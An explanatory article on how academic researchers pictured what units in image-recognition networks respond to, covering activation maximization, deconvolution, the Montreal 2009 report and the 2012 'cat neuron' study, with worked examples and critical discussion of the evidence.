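# Activation maximization and deconvolution: how academic vision research pictured neural network units before feature visualization

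## What did researchers want to see inside a vision network?

Activation maximization and deconvolution are techniques for picturing what a unit in an image-recognition network responds to. A unit is one of the network's hundreds of thousands of artificial neurons. Activation maximization synthesizes an image that makes the unit respond strongly. Deconvolution starts with a real photograph and traces the unit's response back to the pixels that caused it. University groups in Montreal, New York, Oxford, Freiburg, Cornell and Wyoming developed these techniques between 2009 and 2017, and researchers at Google and OpenAI later built on them under the name feature visualization.

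Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it classifies photographs well, and nobody chooses what any single unit computes. AlexNet, which many of these groups studied, has 60 million such numbers. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues hoped that looking inside would suggest better designs and give newcomers some intuition. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University had already improved a design this way in 2013, when they used deconvolution pictures to choose smaller filters and so reached the best result of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yosinski's group also fed webcam video to its own close copy of AlexNet and found a part of the fifth layer that responded to the faces of people, cats and lions. The network had learned to detect faces while learning to classify other things,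 and its output labels didn't show this because ImageNet has no class for faces.

### The parts of a vision network

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function to get its activation. With inputs x, weights w, bias b and function f, the activation is a = f(w·x + b). Units form layers. Each layer takes its inputs from the layer below, and the lowest takes them from the pixels. In AlexNet and most of its successors, f(z) = max(0, z). This function, called rectification or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The earlier networks in the 2009 Montreal work used the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

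Each unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share a set of weights called a filter. All the units that apply the same filter make up a channel. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 activations. Researchers often use "unit" to mean a whole channel in such a network.

Suppose a picture is one row of seven pixels, 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, dark on the left and bright on the right, and the filter has two weights, −1 and +1. Sliding the filter along the row gives 0 0 1 0 0 0, so the channel is active only at the step from dark to bright. A step from bright to dark would give −1 at the same place, and rectification would turn it into 0. Max pooling, which follows some convolutional layers, then keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. With neighbourhoods of two, the row becomes 0 1 0. If the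 edge moves one pixel to the right, the filter's output changes to 0 0 0 1 0 0, but the pooled row is still 0 1 0. Pooling makes the network tolerant of small shifts by discarding the edge's exact position, which makes it harder for any method to work backwards from a unit to the pixels.

Each unit in the last layer outputs the score for one class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the highest score stays at 2 while the others drop to 0 and −1, its probability rises to 0.84. An image can therefore raise the probability of a class without containing more evidence for it, so it matters whether a researcher maximizes the score or the probability.

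Training and visualization both use gradients. A gradient lists how fast an output changes with each adjustable number. During training, the image stays fixed and the algorithm adjusts the weights using the gradient of the error with respect to them. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe activation maximization as nearly the same procedure, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Each step replaces the image x with x + η ∂a/∂x, where a is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. For a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the gradient ∂a/∂x has 154,587 entries, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so it has the same shape as the image.

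### Why the first layer is easy and the rest are not

A first-layer unit has one weight for every pixel value in its patch, so its weights can be printed as a small picture. This picture, or filter, shows the pattern to which the unit responds most, because among all inputs of a given norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), the weighted sum w·x is largest when x is proportional to w. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues noted in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that such filters usually look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits. In networks trained on patches of natural photographs, they look like edges, or more exactly Gabor filters, which are short stretches of stripes that fade out towards the sides.

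A second-layer unit also has weights, but they apply to the channels of the first layer, of which there may be dozens, instead of to red, green and blue. If the layers were linear, multiplying the two sets of weights together would give a single filter in pixels. With rectification, the pixel pattern that drives a second-layer unit is v·D(x)·W, where W holds the first-layer weights, v holds the unit's own weights, and D(x) is a table of ones and zeros that marks which first-layer units are active for the image x. Because this pattern changes with the image, there is no single filter to print. Each further layer adds another table like D(x).

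Looking only at the first layer can also mislead. Erhan's group trained a network on natural image patches, and its first-layer filters looked poor. Once they had a way to picture the second layer, they found Gabor-like patterns and gratings there, and remarked that they might have dismissed the model based on its first layer alone.

### From layer-by-layer training to AlexNet

The Montreal group worked on a kind of network that few vision researchers train now. Until 2006, Erhan and his co-authors recount, researchers had no efficient way to train densely connected networks of many layers. Geoffrey Hinton's group then found that they could train the layers one at a time, without labels, and use the result as a starting point for ordinary training. In a deep belief network, each layer begins as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer probability model that learns to fit its input data.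 Once the first has learned, its weights stay fixed, and a second learns to model its outputs. An autoencoder serves a similar purpose by compressing and reconstructing its input. An encoder turns the input x into a code h(x), and a decoder g learns to make g(h(x)) as close to x as possible. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted image and has to restore the clean one, which stops it from merely copying its input.

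The images were tiny, 28 by 28 pixels for the digits and 12 by 12 for the photographic patches, and the networks' units had no labels. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It won that year's ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent (the share of photographs for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses), more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Vision research turned to supervised convolutional networks. This made it easier to check pictures of output units, because each unit now had a label such as "bell pepper". But the hidden units still had no labels, and the search space had grown from a few hundred pixel values to more than 150,000.

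### The preferred stimulus

The idea of describing a unit by the input that excites it most comes from neuroscience. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that he and Torsten Wiesel began their work on the visual cortex after a meeting in the spring of 1958. They showed cats light and dark spots while listening to single cells through a loudspeaker, but the cells did not respond. After hours with one cell, they inserted another slide and "the cell went off like a machine gun", as Hubel put it in a remark quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. According to Scientific American, the cell was responding to the edge of the glass as it moved into place, not to the spot on the slide. Physiologists have since characterized cells in this region by their preferred stimulus, typically a bar or edge at a particular angle. Simple cells need the bar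 at an exact position, while complex cells tolerate a shift.

Hubel and Wiesel found their stimulus by accident, and a physiologist can only report the best of the stimuli tried. For an artificial unit, the whole input-output function is known, so researchers can compute the best stimulus. Berkes and Wiskott (2005) did this in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, four years before the Montreal report. They trained units on image sequences cut from 36 natural photographs to make each unit's output vary as slowly as possible while still carrying information. For each unit, they then calculated the "optimal excitatory stimulus", the input that produces the strongest response among all inputs of a fixed norm. Of the first 100 units, 98 had a Gabor-like optimal stimulus and kept responding when its stripes shifted, much as complex cells do.

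In *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) studied units simple enough that the optimal stimulus could be found almost exactly. Each unit computed a quadratic function of the input, g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c, where the matrix H weights pairs of input values, the vector f weights single values and c is a constant. They showed that the optimal stimulus generally has the form x = (λI − H)⁻¹f, where I is the identity matrix. This leaves only the number λ to find, by adjusting it until x has the required norm. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to use gradient ascent instead.

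This work already shows some of the later problems with optimized images. The optimal stimulus depends on the chosen norm. It looks like f when the norm is very small and is determined by H alone when the norm is very large, so Berkes and Wiskott used the average norm of their training inputs. They also warned that the optimum may be "an atypical, artificial input" that pushes the unit into a state it never reaches on natural images. Because a single image does not show which changes barely affect a unit's response, they moved away from the optimum in the directions in which the response fell least. For one unit, shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle left the response at 99.6 percent of its maximum.

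A group at Stanford extended this analysis to networks of any form. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, the group's software page for a 2010 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues, reports that units with random weights can also have neat, grating-like optimal stimuli, though their invariances look disordered. A neat picture alone is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned anything.

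### Real images or synthetic ones

Yosinski and colleagues sorted the methods for single units into dataset-centric ones, which need images as well as the network, and network-centric ones, which need only the network. The simplest dataset-centric method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the dataset examples that excite the unit most, commonly the top nine. These are natural images, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, one can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch excited it. The collection may also lack the most informative image, and nine examples may cover only one of several things that excite the unit. Yosinski's group found one such channel. Its top nine images contained dog faces and no flowers, yet it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket in a new photograph.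 The synthesized images for that channel gave a partial hint of the flowers.

Deconvolution is a dataset-centric method because it starts from an image. Given a photograph of a bird on a branch, it marks the parts that activated the unit. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to ImageNet networks. In 2014, Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues in Freiburg changed the backward pass and called the resulting method guided backpropagation.

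Network-centric work descends from Erhan's report. Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford applied activation maximization to a very large autoencoder in 2012, and the Oxford paper *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Karen Simonyan and colleagues, applied it to supervised networks. In 2014, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, also at Oxford, worked on the related problem of synthesizing an image that reproduces the activity of a whole layer. Synthesized images are less likely than collected photos to contain features irrelevant to the unit, because little in the process favours them. Without constraints, however, synthesis tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine repetitive texture that no camera would record. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced an extreme example in 2014, unrecognizable images that networks classify confidently.

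Researchers remedied this by pushing the search towards natural-looking images, which blurred the division between the families of methods. By 2016, Nguyen, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues were synthesizing images through a second network trained on ImageNet photographs. In 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert at Google brought the optimization methods together in *Feature Visualization*.

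| Year | Work | Where | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Erhan and colleagues | Montreal | Activation maximization for hidden units |
| 2012 | Le and colleagues | Google, Stanford | Optimized image for a cat-responsive unit trained without labels |
| 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus | New York | Deconvnet pictures of units in an ImageNet network |
| 2013 | *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* | Oxford | Optimized images for ImageNet classes |
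| 2014 | Mahendran and Vedaldi | Oxford | Images reconstructed from a layer's activity |
| 2014 | Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune | Wyoming, Cornell | Unrecognizable images with confident labels |
| 2014 | Springenberg and colleagues | Freiburg | Guided backpropagation |
| 2015 | Yosinski and colleagues | Cornell, Wyoming | Clearer optimized images through combined priors; live viewing software |
| 2016 | Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Wyoming, Freiburg | Optimization through an image generator |
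| 2017 | Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert | Google | *Feature Visualization* |

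## How did activation maximization begin in Montreal?

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent introduced activation maximization in June 2009, in a technical report from the Université de Montréal. They wanted to compare what two kinds of deep network had learned, but error rates did not show this, and printed filters covered only the first layer. They wanted a fast method that could picture a unit in any layer as an input image and work for many types of network.

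The Montreal group first considered picturing each unit with the dataset images that activated it most, but this left open how many images to keep. They pointed out that one could instead search for the input with the highest activation among all possible inputs, not just existing images.

### The search for the best input

The report states the problem as

x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

h(x) is the unit's activation for the input x, ‖x‖ is the norm of the input, and ρ is the norm the researcher allows. "Arg max" means the input at which h is largest. In the report, "activation" means the weighted sum plus the bias, before the sigmoid. Applying the sigmoid wouldn't change which input is best, because the sigmoid always increases, but it flattens out at high values. At a sum of 10 its slope is about 0.00005, so gradient ascent would make very little progress.

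Without the constraint on the norm, a linear unit has no best input, because doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum. For example, if a unit has two inputs, weights (3, 4) and no bias, and ρ = 1, the input (1, 0) gives an activation of 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The best input is the weight vector divided by its norm, √(3² + 4²) = 5. That input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For a first-layer unit, activation maximization therefore returns the unit's filter, apart from its scale. A bias would add the same constant to every activation and leave the best input unchanged.

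Gradient ascent gets close to this answer in a few steps. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. From (1, 0), a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Dividing by its norm, 1.36, brings the input back to norm 1 at about (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is 4.04. The next two rounds raise the activation to 4.56 and then 4.80.

For images, the procedure is the same:

1. Fill the image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
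2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a small step along the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The researcher has to choose a step size and a stopping point. Erhan's group found that a single step size worked best for all the units in a layer. They let pixel values go outside the range of real images, because restricting them gave worse results with digits and because they were looking for something like a filter, which has negative as well as positive values. In their figures, negative values are black, zero is grey and positive values are white. An optimized image can therefore look like a digit but contain pixel values that no scanned digit has.

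The group wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the method was new. Berkes and Wiskott had already computed optimal stimuli using the same norm, but the Montreal report does not cite them. Berkes and Wiskott's analysis relied on quadratic units, whereas the Montreal procedure needs only a gradient. Later researchers made use of the fact that it therefore applies to any network for which one can compute that gradient.

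### Why a second-layer unit is harder

Write s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the sigmoid. Leaving out the biases, a second-layer unit has the activation h(x) = v·s(Wx), where W holds the first-layer filters and v holds the unit's own weights. Its gradient is

∂h/∂x = v·diag(s(Wx)(1 − s(Wx)))·W

where "diag" places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. This is the expression v·D(x)·W for rectified networks, with the slopes of the lower units' sigmoids in place of the ones and zeros. A slope is 0.25 when the lower unit's weighted sum is zero, and it falls towards zero when that unit is almost fully on or off. Because the slopes change with the image, two searches that start in different places may follow different filters and end at different peaks.

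A one-pixel example shows this. Suppose one lower unit detects a bright pixel, with output s(6x₁ − 3), and another detects a dark one, with output s(−6x₁ − 3), where x₁ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A second-layer unit that gives these outputs weights of 2 and 1 has an activation of about 1.91 at x₁ = 1, 0.14 at x₁ = 0 and 0.95 at x₁ = −1. A search that starts at 0.5 climbs to the higher peak, but one that starts at −0.5 climbs to the lower peak and stops there, because any small move back toward 0 would reduce the activation. The gradient doesn't show whether there is a higher peak elsewhere, so the usual precaution is to run the search from several random starts and compare the results.

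### Two other ways to picture a unit

The report compares activation maximization with two other methods. The simpler one, which involves no search, was used by Lee, Ekanadham and Ng in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*. They pictured each second-layer unit as the weighted sum of the first-layer filters that feed it. They trained a deep belief network on 14 by 14 patches of natural images, with a rule that kept most units inactive for most inputs. Most of the second-layer weights were close to zero, so a few filters dominated each sum, and the sums looked like contours, corners and junctions. They also had some evidence that the pictures matched the units' behaviour. When they presented pairs of lines at various angles, the four units they illustrated responded most when the lines matched their strongest filters.

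Erhan and colleagues objected that this linear combination offers no rule for how many filters to keep, and that keeping only the strongest few ignores the rest of the layer below. They also objected that it leaves out the sigmoids. In the one-pixel example, if both weights are 1, the filters +6 and −6 cancel and the picture is blank, even though the unit responds to either a bright pixel or a dark one.

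Still, the gradient formula connects the two methods. If none of the lower units is close to fully on or off, their slopes are similar, and the gradient points roughly in the direction of the linear combination, v·W. Keeping only the largest weights approximates this combination. The linear combination is thus close to a single step of activation maximization from an image that excites the lower units only moderately. Activation maximization recomputes the direction after every step.

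The other method, which the Montreal group also believed to be new, works only for models that can generate images, such as deep belief networks. It clamps a unit to 1, meaning fully on, and generates images from the network under that condition. The procedure alternates between sampling the states of the layer below the unit and those of the unit's own layer, each given the other. Every 100 rounds, it passes the current state down through the lower layers to obtain an image. The average of many such images gives a single picture of the unit. Hinton's group had earlier generated digits of a chosen class by clamping the class label in the same way. The method has no step size to tune, but it depends on the sampling moving freely between different kinds of image, which does not always happen. It also does not work for autoencoders, one of the two kinds of network that the Montreal group wanted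 to compare.

Bayes' rule connects sampling with activation maximization:

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) p(h = 1) / p(x)

Sampling draws images from p(x | h = 1), the distribution of images given that the unit is on. Activation maximization is a search, at least approximately, for the image with the highest p(h = 1 | x), the probability that the unit is on given the image. If almost all the samples are the same image, their average is that image, and p(h = 1 | x) is also highest for that image, so both methods return it.

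Otherwise they can differ, because activation maximization divides by p(x), which measures how common the image is. Suppose a unit is on 10 percent of the time. A certain handwritten 3 makes up 10 percent of all images and 50 percent of those generated with the unit on. A lone stroke makes up 1 percent of all images and 9 percent of those generated with the unit on. Sampling with the unit on produces the 3 more than five times as often as the stroke. But the probability that the unit is on is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.5 for the 3 and 0.09 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 0.9 for the stroke, so activation maximization picks the stroke.

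### What the digits and patches showed

The group trained deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders on two datasets. One was an enlarged version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 2.5 million training images of 28 by 28 pixels that software had made by bending and stretching the originals. The other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. For the digits, the report shows only networks trained without labels, because one cannot sample from a deep belief network after training it further with labels.

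The optimized images for some third-layer units in the digit networks looked like digits, though not quite like any particular one. In the autoencoder trained on patches of natural images, second- and third-layer units appeared to detect corners, among other things. The group took this as a sign that units in higher layers had learned meaningful combinations of features from lower layers.

For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close together, although the report does not list them. This surprised them because a third-layer unit is a highly nonlinear function of its input and could have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these units tend to have a single main peak.

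The agreement between results from nine random starts is weaker evidence for a single peak than it may appear. Random pixels between 0 and 1 are all positive, so the angle between two starting images is only about 41 degrees, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 784 pixels would be almost 90 degrees apart. The searches therefore began in a limited region of the space of possible inputs.

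The group also tested whether the pattern found for one unit excites other units. They fed each unit's optimized image into the network, recorded the activation of every unit, and arranged the results in a grid. They rescaled the grid to offset units that respond to many patterns. The strong values lay on the diagonal, where each unit is paired with its own image, so the patterns were mostly specific to their own units. This rules out the possibility that the search had found a general-purpose pattern that excites every unit. The test cannot show whether a unit also responds to quite different patterns, because the only inputs were the optimized images.

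This specificity does not always hold in larger networks. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of the hartebeest, an antelope that looks much like an impala. An image optimized for an ImageNet network's "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too, and may even excite it more than the hartebeest unit. The image then doesn't show what distinguishes the two units. Maximizing the softmax probability instead of the score favours images that excite only the chosen unit.

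When Erhan and colleagues compared all three methods on the second layer of their deep belief networks, the pictures shared only some features. For digits, the average of the samples nearly always looked like a digit, or like two digits superimposed. Activation maximization gave sharper patterns, and the linear combination seemed to recover only parts of them. The sharper patterns looked more like parts of images than whole ones, as expected from the division by p(x). Erhan and colleagues suggested that such parts may describe a unit more accurately, since a complete sample also reflects all the other units that helped to generate it. They still saw a use for both approaches. Sampling produces examples, and the viewer has to find what they have in common. With activation maximization, the viewer sees a feature and has to imagine which examples would fit it.

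The group preferred activation maximization because its results looked "more interesting", but admitted they had no objective measure for comparing the methods. Later groups also relied heavily on visual comparison. A sharp picture is easier to interpret than a blurred average, but a blurred superposition of two digits may better describe a unit that responds to both.

### A first use of the method

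The group soon used the method to study how networks learn. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues asked why networks perform better when their layers first learn without labels. They pictured the same units of a deep belief network before and after 7.5 million further updates with labels. The pictures barely changed, the first layer's least and the third layer's most. The group took this as support for their hypothesis that training first without labels confines a network to a region of possible weights that it hardly leaves afterwards.

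In the pre-trained network, first-layer units appeared to detect strokes, second-layer units parts of digits, and third-layer units whole digits. In networks trained only with labels, the first-layer pictures still showed localized features, but the second- and third-layer pictures were hard to interpret. Pre-trained networks also made fewer errors. Among networks with two hidden layers, the average error rate on MNIST was 1.37 percent with pre-training and 1.77 percent without it. Whether clear pictures indicate good features remains uncertain, because the comparison involves only one kind of task, and an uninterpretable picture could equally mean that a unit's function is hard to summarize in one image.

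Most random starts again led to nearly the same pattern. But Erhan and colleagues conceded that a single image "does not do justice to the non-linear nature of that feature", since it leaves out the set of other patterns that excite the unit. In his Microsoft talk *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan described tools under development to display this set, which he called the unit's invariance manifold.

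### Why one answer was not enough for larger networks

In the 2009 report, Erhan and colleagues found that the search no longer converged to a single answer when they enlarged the natural image patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels. Sampling also failed, because the samples for one unit fell into many distinct groups and their average was not interpretable. They attributed these failures to the variety of the images, and argued that the methods may have worked earlier only because digits and very small patches are simple to model. They doubted that a higher-layer unit would have a simple representation in large images, but hoped that convolutional networks would help.

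Convolutional networks made large images manageable. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) trained a convolutional deep belief network on full-sized images and reported edges in its first layer, object parts in its second and objects in its third. But single units in ImageNet networks still have to respond to things that look nothing alike. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shop front seen from the car park.

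They called these different types of image the facets of a unit and tried to picture each one separately. For each class, they sorted the roughly 1,300 training images into ten groups, averaged 15 similar images from each group, and started activation maximization from each average instead of from noise. For the "bell pepper" unit, this produced red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. In the first two layers of their network, a close copy of AlexNet, they noticed no facets. From the third layer upwards, the facets differed more and more, first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object.

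The starting image often determined which facet appeared. Nguyen and colleagues made a series of blends between two training images of ostriches, one a close-up of heads against the sky and the other a view of birds on a distant plain. Searches that started from the blends ended in one type of scene or the other, not a mix. As in the one-pixel example, there are two peaks, with a boundary between the starting points that lead to each.

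Yet different starts do not always reveal different facets. For one hidden unit, searches that began from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended in something like a yellow dog. A search that started from a stuffed pepper produced a whole pepper. The researchers offered several explanations, including that whole peppers are so much more common in the training images that far more starting points lead to them. According to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, different random starts often give similar results in large networks as well. The agreement that surprised the Montreal group is thus fairly common, but in larger networks it does not show that a unit prefers only one kind of input.

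The inference can fail even for a unit with only one peak. Cadena, Weis and colleagues demonstrated this in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) with a model of a complex cell that combines several simple cells with slightly unequal weights. The model gives at least 80 percent of its maximum response at every position of the stripes, but it responds slightly more to one position than to any other. Gradient ascent tends to find that position wherever it starts. The resulting image shows one patch of stripes, as it would for a simple cell, and doesn't show that the complex cell tolerates shifts.

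To find the changes a unit tolerates, Cadena's group optimized a batch of images together. Their objective adds up the activations for all the images, a term that rewards resemblance to natural images, and λ times the smallest distance between any two images in the batch. Raising λ forces the images apart. Activation then drops immediately if the unit responds to only a narrow range of images, but if the unit tolerates some kind of change, the images can differ in that way with little loss of activation. On the model complex cell, the method produced stripes at evenly spaced positions.

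They then applied it to VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet network. In one early convolutional layer, they could increase the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while keeping the average activation above 90 percent of its maximum. The largest increases should be read with caution, because the ratio becomes very large whenever ordinary random starts produce almost identical images. A network with the same structure but random weights tolerated much less variation between images, so most of this tolerance came from training. One unit in that layer responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or orientation of the grid lines.

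## What did the 2012 cat neuron show?

Erhan and colleagues had doubted that a unit high in a network would have a simple picture once images were larger than small patches. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) obtained such pictures from a network that took 200-by-200-pixel colour images. One looked like a human face, one like a human body and one like a cat's face.

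The group, at Stanford and Google, wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect a kind of object from unlabelled images. They were inspired by the "grandmother neuron", a conjectured brain cell that responds to only one kind of object, or even one person. If a network could form such a unit, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

### A billion connections and no labels

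The training set contained one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. To estimate how common faces were, the group ran an existing face detector on 100,000 random 60-by-60-pixel patches. The detector found faces in fewer than 3 percent of them.

The network was an autoencoder with 1 billion trainable connections and nine layers, arranged in three identical stages. In each stage, the first layer filtered the input, the second pooled the outputs of neighbouring filters, and the third evened out contrast by subtracting the average activity of the surrounding units and dividing by the typical size of that activity. Each filtering unit in the first stage received a patch of 18 by 18 pixels. Units at different positions did not share weights, as they would in a convolutional network, so the "cat neuron" was a single unit rather than a whole channel.

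For each training image, every stage tries to minimize

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

Here x is the input to the stage, W₁ holds the encoding weights, and W₂ holds the decoding weights. Hⱼ gives equal weight to all the filters in pool j, ε is a small constant, and λ is 0.1. The first term measures the error in reconstructing the input. The second penalizes the outputs of the pooling units, which keeps most of them low.

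The penalty also affects which filters end up in the same pool. Suppose two filters respond to an image with outputs of 3 and 4. If they share a pool, they add √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the penalty, but in separate pools they add 3 + 4 = 7. Training therefore tends to put filters that respond to the same images into the same pool. If a small change in the image then weakens one filter's response and strengthens its neighbour's, the pooled output hardly changes. The network can thus learn to tolerate changes in an object's appearance without being told which images show the same object.

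Le and colleagues trained all three stages together on 1,000 machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total, for three days.

### How the group found the three units

Training did not indicate which unit, if any, responded to faces, so the group tested the units on 37,000 labelled pictures. Of these, 13,026 showed faces and the rest were random images from ImageNet. The group resized the pictures to fill the area visible to the top units, so a unit did not have to detect a small face in a large scene.

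For every unit, the researchers recorded the lowest and highest activation on the test set and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between them. At each threshold, they classified an image as a face if the unit's activation was above it. They kept each unit's best accuracy across the 20 thresholds and reported the result for the best unit. They repeated the search with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, and with 13,026 images of human bodies and 23,974 images without a body. In all three test sets, about 35 percent of the images show the object, so always answering "no" would be right 64.8 percent of the time.

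| Accuracy in percent | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit in the untrained network | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| K-means | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

The figures in the paper's text and tables differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. Elsewhere the paper gives 76.7 percent for bodies, 74.8 percent for cats and 67.2 percent for the best linear filter on cats.

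The linear filters were 100,000 random patches from the training images. The group measured how closely every test image matched each patch and kept the patch that classified best. K-means, a simple method that sorts images around typical examples, and two ordinary deep autoencoders ran on the same 1,000 machines for three days. None of these three did better than 72.5 percent on faces, so computing power alone does not explain the result.

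An accuracy of 74.8 percent is modest for a cat detector. The unit made about 7,160 errors on the 28,409 images, while always answering "no" would have made 10,000. The paper does not list missed cats and false alarms separately. If all the errors were missed cats, the unit found only 28 percent of the cats. If they were all false alarms, it responded to 39 percent of the images that did not come from the cat collection. The true figures lie between these extremes.

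Le and colleagues tested the face unit more thoroughly. Its response was robust when they shifted and rescaled 10 face images, and when they used 10 sequences of heads turning in three dimensions. They also removed every training image in which the face detector found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy on faces dropped from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, slightly below that of the best linear filter. This is good evidence that much of the unit's selectivity came from the faces in the videos. The paper reports no similar experiment for cats or bodies. The famous cat neuron is therefore supported by less evidence than the face neuron, and it is also the least accurate of the three.

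### What choosing the best unit does to the figures

The group chose the unit and its threshold using the same images on which they reported its accuracy, though the network had not trained on those images. A cleaner test would choose the unit and threshold on half of the images and measure the accuracy on the other half. The paper does not report such a test or the number of units searched.

Luck can't have contributed much. With test sets this large, the sampling error of an accuracy near 75 or 80 percent is about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Even among a million equally good units, the luckiest would score only about one point above its true accuracy.

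A larger concern is that a search over many units can find one that responds to some other difference between the two sets of images. The faces and the cats came from different collections than the images they were mixed with. If the pictures in one collection were framed in a characteristic way, a unit sensitive to framing would score well. This is less of a concern for the body test, because both kinds of image came from the same pedestrian-detection benchmark, and the best unit there still reached almost 77 percent. For faces, the drop after retraining makes it unlikely that such a difference explains the whole result, but for cats it still might.

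The untrained network is a partial control. It has the same structure and number of units, and the group searched it using the same images and thresholds. Its best units beat always answering "no" by only 1.2 to 2.2 points, while training added another 14.7 points for faces, 10.3 for bodies and 8.6 for cats. Searching through many units is therefore not enough to produce the reported accuracies. But units with random weights may respond much more alike than trained units do. If so, the search through the untrained network had fewer distinct candidates, and the comparison understates what selection can contribute. The linear filters are a useful second comparison because they are also the best of a large number and come from real images. The trained units beat them by about 7 to 9 points.

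Coates, Huval and colleagues replicated the study in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) and got similar results. They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, using three machines with graphics processors instead of 1,000 ordinary machines. The network's best units reached 88.2 percent accuracy for faces, 80.2 percent for upper bodies and 73.0 percent for cats. The best unit in an untrained network reached 64.8 percent, against 64.7 percent for guessing, so in this case selecting the best unit did almost nothing by itself to raise accuracy. The replication was not fully independent, since Andrew Ng took part in both studies and Le helped with the second. Like the first study, it also reported the best unit's highest accuracy on the labelled images.

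Coates and colleagues then trained a network with 11 billion parameters and 18 filters at each position instead of 8. Its best units did worse on all three objects, scoring 69.4 percent for cats. This is evidence that a larger pool of candidates was not what produced high scores.

### What the optimized image adds

After choosing the units, Le and colleagues visualized them in two ways. They displayed the 48 test images that activated the face unit most, and applied activation maximization with the norm of the input fixed at 1. They noted that the top test images can reflect noise and that activation maximization can get stuck at a local maximum. In their view, the results confirmed that the unit had learned the concept of a face.

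The optimized image provides evidence that the accuracy figure doesn't. The search uses only the network's weights, so the makeup of the test set can't affect it once the unit is chosen. If a unit had scored well because of a typical background, the search would probably have produced a picture of that background. The face unit's picture is therefore evidence that facial structure excites the unit. The evidence is weaker for the cat and body units, whose pictures are harder to make out. HEXUS, a technology news site, described the face as "a lot more distinct" than the other two.

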